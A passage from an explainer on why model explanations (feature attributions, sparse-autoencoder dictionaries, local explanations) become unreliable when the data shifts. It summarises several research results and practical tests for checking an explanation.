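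Their example is a model that labels single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the method replaces the word with a placeholder for hidden text and measures how far the predicted probability falls. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "good" a 95% chance of being positive. If one happens to give the placeholder 90% and the other 10%, the word's importance is 5 points in the first model and 85 points in the second, even though the two models may treat every real word alike.

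Hase and colleagues propose adding incomplete inputs to the training data. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Without such training, the choice of replacement for missing words made a large difference. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

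The extra training also changed how good explanations appeared to be. One common test removes the words that an explanation selects and measures how much confidence the model loses. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the best selection found by random search lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models, but by only 32 in models trained on incomplete texts. Much of the apparent quality had come from the ordinary models' erratic behaviour on incomplete text. The remedy requires control over training, and the explanations then describe the retrained model, so it doesn't help someone who has to judge a finished model from another company.

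### Explanations from real data only

Another way to avoid artificial inputs is to use only real data and the model's predictions for them. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, score a feature by how typical its value is of the predicted class:

$$\text{score}_s = p_s(x_s \mid \text{same prediction}) - p_s(x_s \mid \text{other predictions}).$$

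Here $x_s$ is the value of feature $s$ in the explained input, and each $p_s$ is the density of that value among the real inputs that received the prediction in question. If the word "dull" is common in reviews that the model classifies as negative and rare in other reviews, it gets a high score in a negative review.

Li and Ting tested the method, DFAX, on ten datasets by restoring features in order of importance and averaging the model's confidence across the steps. DFAX scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for a local method that also uses real data and 0.55 for a common approximation of Shapley values, which was below the 0.58 for a random order. However, the test replaces missing features with random numbers, so it relies on the kind of artificial input that DFAX avoids.

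For checking coverage, the method has two larger drawbacks. First, it assumes that the explained input comes from the same distribution as the data. If a feature has a value far outside the usual range, both densities are close to zero and so is the score, even if that value determined the prediction. Second, the method can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions on the available data, so the two models in the first table would get identical explanations. Altered inputs can reveal such a difference, so they are still worth using, provided the alterations resemble what the new source might contain.

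### Faithfulness depends on the population

Even a method that never alters an input can be faithful for one population and not for another. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that make this explicit:

- **Consistency** is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction.
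- **Sufficiency** is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if its own explanation is different. If "contains a zebra" explains why the model labelled one picture "savannah", other pictures with zebras should get that label too.

Both probabilities depend on which inputs are common. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser can ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. The switch model from earlier sections shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model answers yes when its output is positive, and the explanation of a "yes" is "$x_1$ is positive". This explanation has a sufficiency of 0.99 if the switch is on for 2% of inputs, but 0.70 if it is on for 60%, because when the switch is on, the sign of $x_1$ is irrelevant and the model answers yes only half the time.

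An experiment with income data compared four explanation methods for the same model on two populations of test examples. Each person with a low income had a 75% chance of being placed in the first population, and each person with a high income had a 25% chance. Anchors, which explains a prediction by a simple rule such as "no capital gains and at most nine years of education", was the most consistent in the first population, at 0.934. Coarsely rounded Shapley values were the most consistent in the second, at 0.885.

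Consistency levels are hard to compare across the two populations. About nine in ten people in the first have low incomes, so even a meaningless explanation would have a consistency of roughly 0.8 there, against 0.5 in the second. The change in the methods' ranking is more informative. Nobody in either population was unusual, and only the mix had changed, yet a developer who chose a method using one population would have chosen the wrong one for the other.

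### Image explanations after a shift

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) tested methods that explain an image by selecting a few important regions. It used the insertion score, as in the DFAX tests, but with image regions instead of features. The paper's own method slightly varies the network's weights and gives priority to regions where the network's response stays stable. The table gives scores for a bird classifier.

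| Images | Existing method | Their version | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds from the training source | 0.725 | 0.737 | |
| Birds from another collection | 0.523 | 0.556 | 16% |
| Distorted birds from the training source | 0.368 | 0.380 | 3% |
| Objects that are not animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 9% |

The repair recovers little of the large loss, but it's unclear how much of that loss is due to the explanations. A model is usually less confident on unfamiliar images, which lowers the insertion score even if the explanation ranks the regions perfectly. The deletion score, which is measured by hiding the regions in order and should be low, improved from 0.027 to 0.017 on the other bird collection, probably also because the model was less confident. A fairer test would divide each score by the model's confidence on the complete image.

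### Dictionaries for language models

Tools that break a language model's activations into recognisable features have a similar problem. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Developers fit the list of these directions, called a dictionary, to activations from ordinary text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that on unfamiliar text the model uses other directions, which the dictionary captures poorly.

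Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary can keep only one direction. On the new text, the mean squared activation is 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. The best choice is the first axis, which loses 1. A dictionary whose direction is 30° off loses 3. In general, if $\Delta$ measures the gap between the dictionary's main directions and the best ones for the new text, Lim and colleagues prove that

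$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\leq\; \text{extra loss} \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2,$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the mean squared activations along the $d$ principal directions of the new text, from largest to smallest, and $r$ is the number of directions kept. In the example, $\Delta^2 = 0.5$ and both bounds equal 2.

Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the directions the model uses on the new text, then refits it to activations from that text. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and took under three seconds on the two smaller models in the table. The first measure is how much the model's score for its answer drops when the 32 most important features are removed, on a normalised scale where higher is better. The second is how much the model's prediction error changes when the explainer's reconstruction replaces the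 original activations, and it should be near 0.

| Model and new text | Effect of top features, before | After | Change in error, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, recent web pages | 1.017 | 1.494 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that invite invented answers | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.652 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that invite invented answers | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.065 | 0.060 |

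Refitting the dictionaries helped the small models a lot but barely helped Llama, the largest. The gain doesn't measure how much damage the shift did, since refitting might also raise scores on familiar text.

The geometric account is incomplete too. When Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary and changed nothing else, the gap for GPT-2 on the second kind of text closed completely, but the effect of the top features fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The theorem is about how much of the activations the dictionary can reproduce, which is evidently different from whether its features are the ones that matter.

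An unadapted dictionary can even give a feature group the wrong sign. Lim and colleagues examined three features on a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American". Together, the features counted against words for nationalities before the repair (a score of −0.55) and in favour of them afterwards (1.39). One prompt isn't much evidence, but a researcher who used the original dictionary to trace an unusual answer could have drawn the opposite conclusion about it.

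### How many examples an auditor needs

A regulator or a group of users may see only a company's decisions and the explanation for each. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many such cases an auditor needs to verify that the explanations match the model. They treat a local explanation of an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should agree with the model $f$ inside that region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that $g_x$ and $f$ disagree on more than a chosen share of the inputs in $R_x$.

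To judge one explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall into its region. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a random input falls into the smallest region. The theorem states that for any auditing procedure, there are a classifier and an explanation method for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is at most

$$n = \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\epsilon}},$$

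where $\epsilon$ is the error that the auditor tolerates and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the number of cases needed therefore grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. A matching result shows that a number proportional to $1/\lambda$ is also enough, apart from logarithmic factors. If a region contains one input in a thousand, a thousand cases will include only about one that can test it.

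In high dimensions, the regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one label to the middle sphere and the other to the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 10 dimensions, that is about one input in 20,000. With 100, it is less than one in $10^{47}$, so no auditor could collect enough cases.

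Dasgupta and colleagues found a related limit for explanations that must match exactly. If no two inputs receive the same explanation, no number of cases is enough to tell whether the explanations are consistent. Even when explanations repeat, the check can take many cases. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves and perfect explanations of its own predictions, their estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9, although the true value was 1.

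The auditing theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no obvious region. It also doesn't apply to developers who can run the model, since they can create as many inputs in a region as they like. But if those inputs are artificial, the earlier problem returns, and developers may have as few real inputs near an unfamiliar one as auditors do. Even a successful audit would leave some doubt, because someone who controls the model and the explanation method can deliberately make explanations misleading.

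### Testing an explanation before relying on it

A developer with access to the model can test an explanation in several ways, preferably on inputs from the new source.

Agreement between explanation methods is only informative if the methods make different assumptions. For the second model in the first table, LIME, the gradient and the usual Shapley values would all give 11 and −10, because they all change one feature without the other. Conditional Shapley values, which fill in only values that fit the known features, would give 0.5 and 0.5. From this disagreement, the developer can infer that the first explanation depends on feature combinations missing from the training data, and can then look for those combinations in the new data. For images, a simple version of this test is to replace masked patches with black, then with the average colour, and then with parts of other images, and check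 whether the same regions remain important.

**Stability.** In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure how far an explanation moves on average, $\Delta$, after a change that should matter little, and score its reliability as $1/(1+\Delta)$. The changes include adding slight noise to the input, adding a redundant feature, retraining the model and shifting the data mildly. The redundant feature is a useful test because real tables often contain the same quantity twice, such as a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. When the researchers duplicated a sensor reading, integrated gradients split the importance almost equally between the copies, so each looked less important than the reading was.

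Stability can't replace the other tests. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect stability score of 1 but contains no information about the model. In one comparison, the features selected by such an explanation were useless for predicting the target, while those selected by a gradient method predicted it well despite a stability over time of only 0.21. The method that Sengupta and colleagues favour gets a perfect score by construction. A good explanation also has to change when the model switches to another rule on the new data.

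The most direct test is to change the feature named in the explanation and observe the output. The change should be realistic, unlike a black patch. A good example is DeGrave and colleagues' swap of side markers between two chest X-rays, with random patches as a control. If changing the named feature has no more effect than changing random ones, the explanation is probably wrong, unless a second feature carries the same information. To check for this, the developer should also try changing both features together.
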